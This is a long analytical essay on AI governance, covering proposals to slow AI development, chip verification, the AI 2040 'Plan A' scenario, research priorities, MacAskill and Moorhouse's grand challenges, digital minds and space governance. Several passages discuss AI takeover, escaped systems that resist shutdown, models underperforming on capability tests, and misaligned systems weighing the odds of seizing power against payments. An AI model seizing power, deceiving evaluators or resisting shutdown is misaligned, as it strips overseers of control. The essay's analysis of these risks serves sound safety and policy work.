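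Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Engineers have to design the hardware and test its security, both governments have to try to break it, and then someone has to mass-produce it. Milton expects that a hurried deal would use whatever tools already exist. Like IFP, he estimates that only about 50 engineers work on the problem.

These tools work only at sites that inspectors know about. Looking for secret data centres is difficult, partly because developers can spread one training run over many sites. Tracking chips from the factory onwards seems more promising. A chip could also help to prove its location by sending signed replies to messages from known locations, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. The chip signs with a private key stored inside it, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location.

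An agreement also has to specify when to slow down. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. IFP proposes an if-then form of pacing (deliberate slowing). Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set a limit on how much is acceptable. A company that passed this threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power into applications of existing AI or into making further research safer. The weak point is measurement, because a threshold based on dangerous abilities is of little use if the model can recognise the test and perform below its ability.

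*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes set checkpoints at which the developer would have to present an affirmative case that the next stage was safe before continuing. Technical staff and leaders would each be able to trigger an emergency pause, so either group could act if the other was reluctant.

Christiano explains in his second lecture why shutting down a system that has already escaped is harder than it sounds. Such systems could have advantages in hacking, persuasion and robotics. Those with the power to switch AI off may also be slow to do so, because giving it up while competitors keep theirs is risky. These difficulties favour deciding in advance who can order a shutdown, and which hospitals, banks and power grids would need to keep running without AI.

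Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, has suggested less drastic ways to slow AI research. A regulator could require each company to use a minimum share of its computing power to serve customers, then raise the share to slow research or lower it to speed research up. Another rule could let companies use a model internally only if its training had finished at least six months earlier, which would slow every round of an intelligence explosion. Both rules would need inspectors who could see how a company uses its chips.

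Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, says most of the institutions that advanced AI requires don't exist. He wants organisations that evaluate models independently, investigate incidents and check companies' safety claims. Many could attract substantial philanthropic money but lack people willing to found them.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most detailed attempt to fit these pieces together is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A". The same non-profit published *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, is a recommendation. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, and in 2040 with it.

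The plan has roughly five stages:

1. The deal. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and other countries join. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as arms control. Neither side has to cut corners on safety for fear that the other will race ahead.
2. Declaration and freeze. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while existing ones keep running. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that governments could get about 99% of computing power declared.
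3. Slow development. After long negotiations training resumes, under national regulators and a cap that lasts from 2030 to 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes data centres that the two sides audit for each other, with verification tools that are one to two years away.
4. A pause at the level of top human experts. It begins in the mid-2030s, and researchers use it to work on alignment before anyone builds a system beyond that level.
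5. Superintelligence in 2040, once they have enough confidence in their methods.

Life would still change very quickly during the slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of the Kokotajlo interview, says the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. In the project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. Under Plan A, people would therefore not have to give up most of the benefits of AI for a decade, but they would still face nearly all the social upheaval.

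The plan also includes measures against cheating. *What Plan A cannot verify*, a generally critical essay, explains that each side's newest computers are on territory the other can reach, so a country that broke the deal could quickly lose the machines it needed to win. The scenario considers a covert Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail.

Secret AI development is also one reason the project prefers a slowdown to a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. If 1% of the world's computing power went undeclared, secret developers under a slowdown would compete with legal research that had up to 99 times as much. Under a permanent pause there would be no legal research, so secret developers could eventually pull ahead of everyone. The project also expects a permanent pause to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would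 resume, perhaps in worse political conditions.

*What Plan A cannot verify* objects that people have to interpret the evidence from inspections, such as by deciding whether a discrepancy in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. A government that badly wanted the deal to survive might choose the innocent explanation. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that political leaders would accept the safety community's picture of AI as early as the plan assumes. The reader also thought that a US government alarmed enough to sign the deal might take over the AI companies instead, a possibility the plan leaves out.

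The dates may be a more serious problem. If Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is even roughly right, a deal in 2029 could easily come too late. Anyone who accepts his timing should give the first two stages priority over the last three, and favor tools that engineers can finish in months.

### What technical researchers would fund

Plan A assumes that researchers will know how to use the extra time it gives them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists which technical work was most promising across 105 research areas, leaving out governance. Of the 515 researchers invited, mostly people who had written important papers in each area, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. They came from universities, companies and civil society.

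Respondents scored areas they knew about from 1 to 5 on two statements. For importance, the statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. These five areas came top:

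| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

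The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. Oversight of agents had nine ratings on each question, so its high score is more reliable. Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities, and that pattern is more informative than the ranking.

Eight other areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. They involved either security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting their weights, or a deep understanding of how models work. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes over several years. Christiano's plan for slowing down depends heavily on the security work, and $10 million over two years apparently isn't enough to fund it. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, and its threshold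 for severe harm is far below the loss of human control, so respondents weren't necessarily ranking ways to prevent a takeover.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Two less familiar proposals, like the backup plans on Finnveden's list, are for cases where alignment has partly failed. One is for developers to make credible deals with AI systems that may be misaligned, offering them something they want in return for honest work or for revealing that their goals differ from the developer's. The other is to train systems to be risk-averse, so they prefer a modest sure gain to a small chance of an enormous one.

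They work best together. For example, a misaligned system might estimate that an attempt to seize power has a 30% chance of success, and that success would bring it $100 trillion in resources while failure would bring nothing. If the system maximizes only expected resources, the attempt is worth $30 trillion to it, and no developer could match that.

Now suppose the system's satisfaction from *x* million dollars is *x*/(*x* + 1). It gets half the maximum possible satisfaction from the first million, and each further million adds less. Seizing power would give it almost 1, so a 30% chance of success is worth about 0.3. A sure payment of $1 million is worth 0.5, so the system accepts it. It would also accept a sure payment of about $430,000.

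The smallest payment the system will accept rises with its confidence of success. At a probability *p*, that payment is *p*/(1 − *p*) million dollars, or $9 million at 90% and $99 million at 99%. These deals are therefore cheapest with early systems that would probably fail, and they offer little protection against a superintelligence that is nearly certain to win.

The system also has to believe that it will receive the money. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will keep its word, the price in the first example rises from $430,000 to $1.5 million. At 25%, no payment is large enough, because a 25% chance of complete satisfaction is worse than a 30% chance. The system has good reasons for doubt, since developers often test AI systems in fictional situations and an AI system can't sue anyone who breaks a promise. A developer could build trust by publishing its commitments,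 keeping small promises where later systems can learn of them, and giving the money to an independent party to hold.

Without an offer, risk aversion may achieve very little. A system that expects the developer to delete it sees cooperation as a certainty of getting nothing, so even a cautious system might prefer the 30% chance. The training also might not work. Developers could reward a system for choosing safe options in small gambles, but it might not be as cautious with the whole world at stake, and that kind of uncertainty makes alignment hard. Still, research on both proposals is easier than securing a treaty, and it doesn't depend on any government.

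### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six months behind America's. If China kept its present pace, the American lead would last about six months if the United States stopped completely, and about a year if it continued at half speed.

That calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's, which seems unlikely. 80,000 Hours attributes much of Chinese progress to American technology. Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, get others through smugglers, and copy American models on an industrial scale, while poor security leaves trade secrets exposed. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. The small size of the American lead is also partly a choice, because the United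 States could close many of these gaps with powers it already has.

The American lead in computing power gives the United States more room to slow down. According to the Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. The United States could in principle match all of China's computing power with a fifth of its own and use the rest for safety research and serving customers. In practice the margin is smaller, since China can rent chips elsewhere and good ideas can partly make up for a chip shortage. Even so, a moderate slowdown with much better security might reduce the American lead only a little or not at all, though a long halt by the United States alone is much harder to defend.

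Any longer slowdown would have to include China. Julian Gewirtz, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese Communist Party's main concern is the security of its own rule. When Chinese officials and scholars warn about loss of control, they mean political control as well as control over AI. He thinks China is most likely to change its policy because of its own sense of the danger, and next most likely because it sees the United States regulating American companies. He would start with steps that each country has its own reasons to take. The two countries set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that neither should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

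### Control for whom

Christiano's definition of a takeover doesn't cover Todd's dictator with an army of obedient machines, although most people would be just as powerless under such a ruler. Some of the measures for slowing AI could make that kind of dictatorship more likely, because chip tracking and the power to shut down data centres would let a government decide who gets to use advanced AI.

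People who put control first generally recognise the danger. MIRI's researchers list lasting authoritarian rule among the catastrophes that governance should prevent, along with loss of control, misuse and war. Plan A makes AI research public partly so that no government can train a secret loyalty into a model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would put the project under a board with binding authority. But a board helps only while the people in charge obey it, and public research helps only if outsiders can check that the systems in use match what the developers published.

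In the model at the start of this section, rule by a tyrant means that *c* is high and *g* is close to zero, so extra work on control adds almost nothing. That is a reason to design control mechanisms that also limit the people who use them. For instance, a large training run could require approval from several independent bodies, any one of which could stop it.

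## The case for preparing for many challenges at once

People could keep control of AI and still end up with a bad future, for example if a tyrant had an army of obedient machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe many other ways this could happen in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They disagree with the view that people will either fail at alignment and lose the future to AI, or succeed and have AI solve their other problems. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving people about ten years to deal with a century's worth of new weapons, new sources of power and new moral questions, many of which wouldn't be about AI.

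### How a century could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate AI's growth by multiplying several trends, using data up to early 2025. Each year, developers put about 4.5 times as much computing power into the largest training runs, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third. Together, these are like increasing training more than tenfold a year, which they estimate also cuts the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability to about a tenth. The computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, even if the models' ability stayed the same.

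The claim that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort comes from dividing AI's annual growth rate of 2,400% by the human rate of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. Human effort doubles in about 18 years and AI effort in about 11 weeks, which is roughly 80 times faster.

This growth makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research, but it matters once AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this point parity and expect it within two decades, perhaps well within one. They estimate how much AI research effort would grow in the decade after parity. In their conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop (AI improving its own software fast enough for progress to accelerate). In the aggressive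 scenario, training runs can still grow and the loop takes hold.

| Growth in the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Ten million times as much effort would not bring ten million times as much progress. To estimate how much it would bring, they use a formula from growth economics:

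> yearly growth in technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

*S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating work when more of them work at once, and the exponent 2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. With these values, 4% annual growth in research effort sustains 1.25% annual growth in technology (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).

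For technology to advance ten times faster, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, to keep up with the rising difficulty, and over ten years that multiplies it by another 29. The total increase is about 620-fold. The conservative scenario provides ten million-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would be enough for about three hundred years of progress. (They elsewhere give the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their table, but the smaller number is already ample.)

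The weak point in this argument is that research also needs laboratories, physical labour and experiments that can't be sped up, such as drug trials. To allow for this, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a thousandfold margin. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance rapidly even if particle physics made no progress. And if experiments were scarce, AI systems could put the equivalent of millions of years of human labour into designing the best ones.

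A footnote that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell gives a much smaller margin. If extra researchers add less and less because the remaining tasks have to be done in sequence, the ten million-fold increase makes technology grow by about 20% a year, only slightly above the tenfold speed-up. This version also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The margin of a thousand therefore depends a good deal on the choice of formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, if countries don't agree to slow AI down.

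### The grand challenges

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the problem of speed by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the United States would bomb Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 it met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results.

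MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these developments grand challenges. A development counts if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, on a scale from immediate, painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. They discuss ten groups:

- AI takeover. They consider this a major and still neglected danger, but leave the details to others.
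- Highly destructive technologies. These include engineered pathogens, vastly larger nuclear arsenals and drone swarms. They calculate that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
- Concentration of power, including through AI-enabled coups.
- Lock-in of values. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI workforce and keep replacing its staff with fresh copies, so that their loyalty never drifted.
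- AI agents and digital minds.
- The governance of space.
- New competitive pressures. The countries that take the most risks might grow fastest and force others to copy them. Competition could also lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI.
- Epistemic disruption. AI could persuade people of falsehoods, or make them so wary of persuasion that they ignored good advice.
- Abundance. AI could make everyone rich, but a few people might keep the gains, or established interests might block them.
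- Unknown unknowns. Few people in 1925 could have predicted most of what happened in the following century.

Measures against one challenge can make another worse, which is a reason to study the challenges together. For example, merging all AGI development into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also make it easier for whoever ran the project to seize power.

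### Why some preparation has to come early

For several challenges besides alignment, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best chances to act will have passed before aligned superintelligence arrives to help. They largely accept that nanotechnology, which they expect late in the intelligence explosion, can be left to aligned superintelligence if alignment is solved.

Early decisions set precedents. For example, the norms that countries are now settling on autonomous weapons could affect whether they build drone armies later. Some work also takes years no matter how much intelligence is available, such as negotiating treaties and teaching officials enough to judge the advice that AI gives them. Leaders often serve long terms, so voters and company boards may already be choosing the people who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

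Bargaining works best before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Both options give the same share on average, so a country would prefer the guarantee only if it valued the first gains more than later ones, as the risk-averse AI systems discussed earlier did.

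Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning all of the world's resources, and each values a share of them at the square root of its size. The gamble is then worth 0.5 to each country, the same as a guaranteed 25%. Each would accept any share above that, which leaves half of the resources to bargain over. If the United States became 90% likely to win, it would demand at least 81% and China would settle for 1%, so only 18% would be left to bargain over, and nothing would be left once either side had won.

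But the agreement has to hold after the race, when the winner has the most power and the least reason to comply. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such promises credible. AI might help, for instance if each country built the treaty into its automated military in a way the other could check. A similar bargain is possible within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States would probably agree today that no small group should control the government, but people who came to expect such power for themselves would be harder to persuade.

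### Why survival might not be enough

Most of these arguments are about avoiding harm. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that avoiding catastrophe would still leave most of the possible value unrealised. He distinguishes surviving (avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and anything else that would make the future nearly worthless) from flourishing (how good the future is if people survive). Forethought's *Supplement* to the series uses a model of the same form as the one in the previous section. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*, where *S* is the probability of surviving this century and *F* is the expected value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best feasible future.

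MacAskill illustrates the argument with an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures worth 10% of the best feasible one, and says numbers like these are close to his views. If the best feasible future counts as 1, the future's expected value is then 0.08. Removing every threat to survival without improving surviving futures would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making surviving futures as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible one would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

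The factor of 36 compares two complete solutions, and nobody is likely to achieve either. With the same numbers, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and one more point of flourishing adds 0.008, a factor of only 8. The table gives both comparisons for these and the other values Forethought considers.

| Chance of survival | Value if people survive | Flourishing ÷ survival, if completely solved | Flourishing ÷ survival, per percentage point |
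|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 | 99 |

The low values for flourishing will surprise many people. They might imagine utopia as today's world without its worst faults and with plenty of the things they already want. MacAskill thinks the best feasible future could exceed that utopia by far more than the utopia exceeds today's world. He argues that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default. He doesn't claim to know what those futures look like. He aims instead for what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, and people make major decisions after careful reflection.

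Forethought also argues that survival work does less good than it appears to, because a world that needs saving probably has other serious problems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance (38 ÷ 40) that the world is the badly run one. The expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average across the two worlds. The size of this effect depends on how strongly bad government and catastrophe are correlated, which Forethought calls debatable. The correlation could even go the other way. For example, if superintelligence takes very little computing power to run, AI takeover is more likely, but a future without a takeover could also achieve more with the same resources.

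Forethought compares the problems of flourishing and survival on scale, neglectedness and tractability, the three factors in 80,000 Hours' framework. It estimates that the flourishing problem is about 100 times greater in scale. It guesses that flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, since most people want to avoid dying but very few care how anyone uses resources outside the solar system. But it thinks flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out.

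Taken literally, that makes work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark", and cites tractability as his reason for not going further. His caution seems right, since the ratio ranges from about a fifth under the most pessimistic estimates to nearly 100,000 under the most optimistic. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, an essay by a supporter on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than MacAskill and ranks work on flourishing above reducing existential risk at the margin.

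### Digital minds

Digital minds may be the clearest case of a problem that people could survive without solving, but that could greatly affect how valuable the future is. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections for digital minds would look like.

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill expects governments to start granting AI systems some rights soon because those rights would be economically useful, just as it is useful for corporations to be able to make contracts. The first rights will therefore probably have little to do with the systems' welfare. He also expects almost all future beings to be digital, so these early decisions could set a precedent for how societies treat most beings that ever exist. Early decisions about the internet still shape it, including its technical protocols and Section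 230, the 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Commercial incentives will make it harder to tell whether an AI system has feelings. Customers want companions that seem human, and convincing imitations of politicians or dead relatives, so developers will build systems that act as if they have feelings whether or not they do. But developers also have reasons to train systems to prefer servitude or to deny that they are sentient. A system's statements about its own experience will therefore be poor evidence of whether it has feelings. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible outcome to factory farming, in which breeders have made chickens as productive as possible without regard for their welfare.

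Rights designed for humans won't always suit digital beings. If each copy of an AI system had one vote and the number of copies doubled every hour, the system would have more votes than a city of a million people within a day. Copying could also undermine the right to leave a job, because a developer can respond to an AI system's resignation by reloading a copy from before it objected. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a right to leave permanently, with a ban on reloading any system that had asked to leave.

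Giving AI systems rights, such as the right to own property and sue, could make an AI takeover more or less likely. An AI system with these rights has less to gain from deception or violence, because it can pursue its goals openly. But if its goals are bad, the rights also give it more resources to start with. Welfare rules could also interfere with some methods for aligning and controlling AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore don't recommend granting as many rights as possible.

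Regulators can act before anyone settles which AI systems are conscious. One proposal is to set minimum standards for sentient systems, which should be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and signal that they want to leave their situation. Since nobody knows which systems are sentient, regulators would have to apply these standards to any system that plausibly is. A separate rule could ban simulating living people without their consent.

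Some of these steps would be useful even if AI systems never had experiences. For example, a system that reports its preferences accurately is easier to check for misalignment. Property rights are riskier, because a government that granted them to millions of systems might find it hard to take them back. MacAskill recommends that major new institutions for superintelligence should lapse unless governments reauthorise them. The same rule might suit early AI rights, because a mistaken precedent would then expire by default. For now, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work is research on which rights would be desirable and under what conditions.

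### Space

Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy output. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if solar farms in space captured 0.1% of that output and turned a tenth of what they captured into useful work, people would have more than a billion times the energy they use now. The first country or company to capture this energy could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia's growth from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times as large by 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Modern Russia still owes much of its power to that land.

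A small lead can become a large one if the growth rate rises. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is always one year ahead stays richer by the same multiple. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the size of an economy at time *t* is *e* to the power of *t*², and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then about 20 times as large as its rival's at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) examines how this kind of growth could give a single country more than 99% of world output, with space resources as one route.

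The leader might also be able to keep others out. Forethought's *Our research* summarises a 2026 analysis by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, who distinguish between soft and hard lock-out. In a soft lock-out, the leader takes scarce assets, such as the best orbits and lunar sites, and denies them to rivals. In a hard lock-out, the leader uses force, for instance by destroying rivals' rockets at launch with space-based interceptors. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, with lock-out adding a little to it, and only about a 5% chance of a decisive strategic advantage.

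On these estimates, permanent domination through space is unlikely, but even a 5% chance may be enough to make it a grand challenge. If domination by one power reduced the value of the future by 2%, and better rules could prevent it entirely, those rules would add 0.1% to the future's expected value (5% × 2%), which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's threshold for a grand challenge.

The United States is the most likely first mover. According to a podcast from Forethought, SpaceX could give it around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying, though rivals could fight back, for example by jamming. Orbital data centres could bring AI and space policy together sooner. Elon Musk has claimed that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, because solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and more constant sunlight. But Forethought's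 *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* concludes that orbital data centres are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030. If companies did build them, inspectors for an AI treaty would presumably have a harder job, since they couldn't simply visit.

The main space law, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, bars countries from claiming territory in space but is much less clear about who owns extracted resources. MacAskill wants countries to agree on a reading that makes simply grabbing resources clearly illegal, which he contrasts with "seizers keepers". Other governments would then have firmer grounds to intervene while they still could. He also thinks the present system might collapse once space becomes valuable enough, so people should work out an alternative in advance.

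The next few years may offer an unusual opportunity to set rules for space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to reach major new agreements on space by around 2027, an estimate based mostly on what senior international civil servants have told them. They suggest rules that take effect only when they are needed. For example, a country might need United Nations approval to claim resources, but only after an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might easily accept such a rule now, while it doesn't restrict them, but they might also abandon it as soon as it does.

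MacAskill and Moorhouse think settlement of other stars could follow soon after the first industry in space. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, one for each galaxy within reach, would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also suspect that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely. They suggest an international rule against sending missions beyond the solar system without a high degree of consensus. That would leave time to work out a fair system, with help from more advanced AI.

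Even a good agreement would be hard to enforce over such distances. Forethought also summarises a proposal by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor for every probe to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI with the power to overrule the colony but programmed to enforce only a narrow universal code. It could stop a colony from creating astronomical suffering or seizing its neighbours' resources. This would solve the enforcement problem, but it would also create a very strong form of lock-in. All the nightwatchmen would be identical, so a mistake in one would be repeated in every colony, possibly permanently.

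### The order of Forethought's 2026 project list

Forethought's 2026 list of eight projects turns this broad agenda into things that someone could start now. They appear roughly in order of how excited the group is about them:

1. An independent organisation to evaluate AI character.
2. Automated macrostrategy, meaning data, tests and tools that make AI better at big-picture strategy.
3. An independent organisation to check AI models for sabotage and backdoors, ideally with staff who have national security experience.
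4. An organisation to broker deals with potentially misaligned AI systems.
5. AI tools that improve public reasoning.
6. AI tools for coordination, such as systems that help negotiators find compromises, or that check whether a party is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets to the others.
7. A think tank for space governance.
8. A coalition of machine-learning researchers who agree to act together, for example by boycotting a developer that crosses a red line.

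The ranking is tentative, and some people at Forethought disagree with parts of it. It matches the concerns of people who put control first much more closely than its underlying theory might suggest. Checks for sabotage, deals with AI systems and tools for verifying agreements would all help to prevent an AI takeover. No project is specifically about digital minds. Space comes seventh, partly because it might matter only late in an intelligence explosion.

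The researchers' coalition comes last, though it probably has the nearest deadline. Technical staff have influence over AI companies because they are hard to replace, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs. Forethought also thinks they are often more public-spirited than their leaders. If each member made an individual pledge, the coalition might avoid breaking antitrust law, and the threat of joint action could be enough to change a company's behaviour.

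### If nobody can align superintelligence

Greg Colbourn, who wants a global moratorium on superintelligence, objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume alignment is possible. He puts the chance of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and thinks most of the remaining 10% depends on luck. The other grand challenges mostly arise only if humans stay in charge, so he thinks working on them now makes little sense.

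A defender of the paper replied by comparing someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. All else equal, preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40% likely and the second thinks is 99% likely. That work is therefore about 0.4 times as important to the first person as to the second, which is not a very large reduction.

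In the *S* × *F* model, completely solving either problem adds 0.09 even if the chance of survival is only 10%, as Colbourn thinks, and *F* is also 10%. MacAskill's argument therefore depends less on survival being likely than on surviving futures being far from the best, so Colbourn's pessimism alone doesn't refute it.

Colbourn's stronger objection is that if the only way to survive is not to build superintelligence, preparing for a world with aligned superintelligence is redundant. But if a moratorium succeeded, people would still have to deal with the AI that already existed, including its use in weapons and surveillance, and they would have more time to set precedents for digital minds. In the model, the gain from improving *F* is proportional to *S*, so anyone who expects a moratorium to work should value the other preparations more.

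MacAskill and Moorhouse do discuss slowing the intelligence explosion, either through safety regulations or by the leading country getting far enough ahead that it can slow down. They also suggest starting it earlier, so that less improvement is left for the fastest phase and progress peaks at a slower pace. Colbourn has a stronger objection to this suggestion. He calls it reckless because nobody knows at what level of ability AI will begin to improve itself rapidly. A developer who hurried towards that point to make it safer could reach it before anyone was ready.

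### Whether surviving futures are worth so little

The value of the future if we survive (*F*) is much harder to estimate than the chance that we survive (*S*). Forethought's *Better Futures* cites surveys of AI researchers and forecasters for *S*. No survey could settle *F*, because people with different values will disagree about it even if they agree on all the facts.

In the model, completely solving flourishing is worth more than completely solving survival only if *S* is larger than *F*. Suppose someone thinks a common-sense utopia is about as good as a future can get and that people will probably reach it if they survive, so they put *F* at 90%. If *S*, the chance of survival, is 80%, guaranteeing survival would add 0.18, while perfecting the future would add only 0.08. Anyone who thinks additional galaxies add little once everyone on Earth has a good life could easily hold this view.

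Forethought defines the best feasible future as one so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one. Such a high standard makes a low *F* more likely. Comparing proportional gains avoids this problem. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% makes the future 25% more valuable in expectation, whatever standard people use. Work on flourishing would match that if it made surviving futures 25% better. Someone who rates *F* at 90% will think this impossible, but for anyone who rates it at 10% there is plenty of room for improvement, and the question is whether people know how to achieve it.

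Disagreement about values also makes that harder. One reader of MacAskill's overview argued that people agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to achieve, so it is easier to unite them against extinction than behind a better future. Viatopia is meant to avoid this problem, since people can want to keep several futures open without agreeing on which is best, and this works as long as nobody wants to close off the futures they don't favor.

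### Whether anyone can steer the far future

Forethought says that if the case for work on flourishing fails, it is probably because the work isn't tractable. Many of the problems involve technologies and political situations that don't exist yet. Superintelligence might undo decisions made today, or make better ones. A sceptic about space policy has argued that rules written before AGI will hardly matter if AGI arrives soon and works as intended. The reply was that AGI might transform technology without replacing every government and treaty, in which case existing rules would still matter to some extent.

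Forethought has two better replies. The first is that work on AI takeover once looked just as speculative, and its own researchers were very sceptical of it, but years of basic research and new organisations made the field tractable. The second is that people can start with what Forethought calls "baby" versions of the problems. Alignment researchers already do this by practising on present-day models, because they can't yet study a superintelligence. Similarly, lawyers could work on asteroid mining before anyone needs to divide up the stars, and developers could decide which values to give current AI systems before building much more powerful ones.

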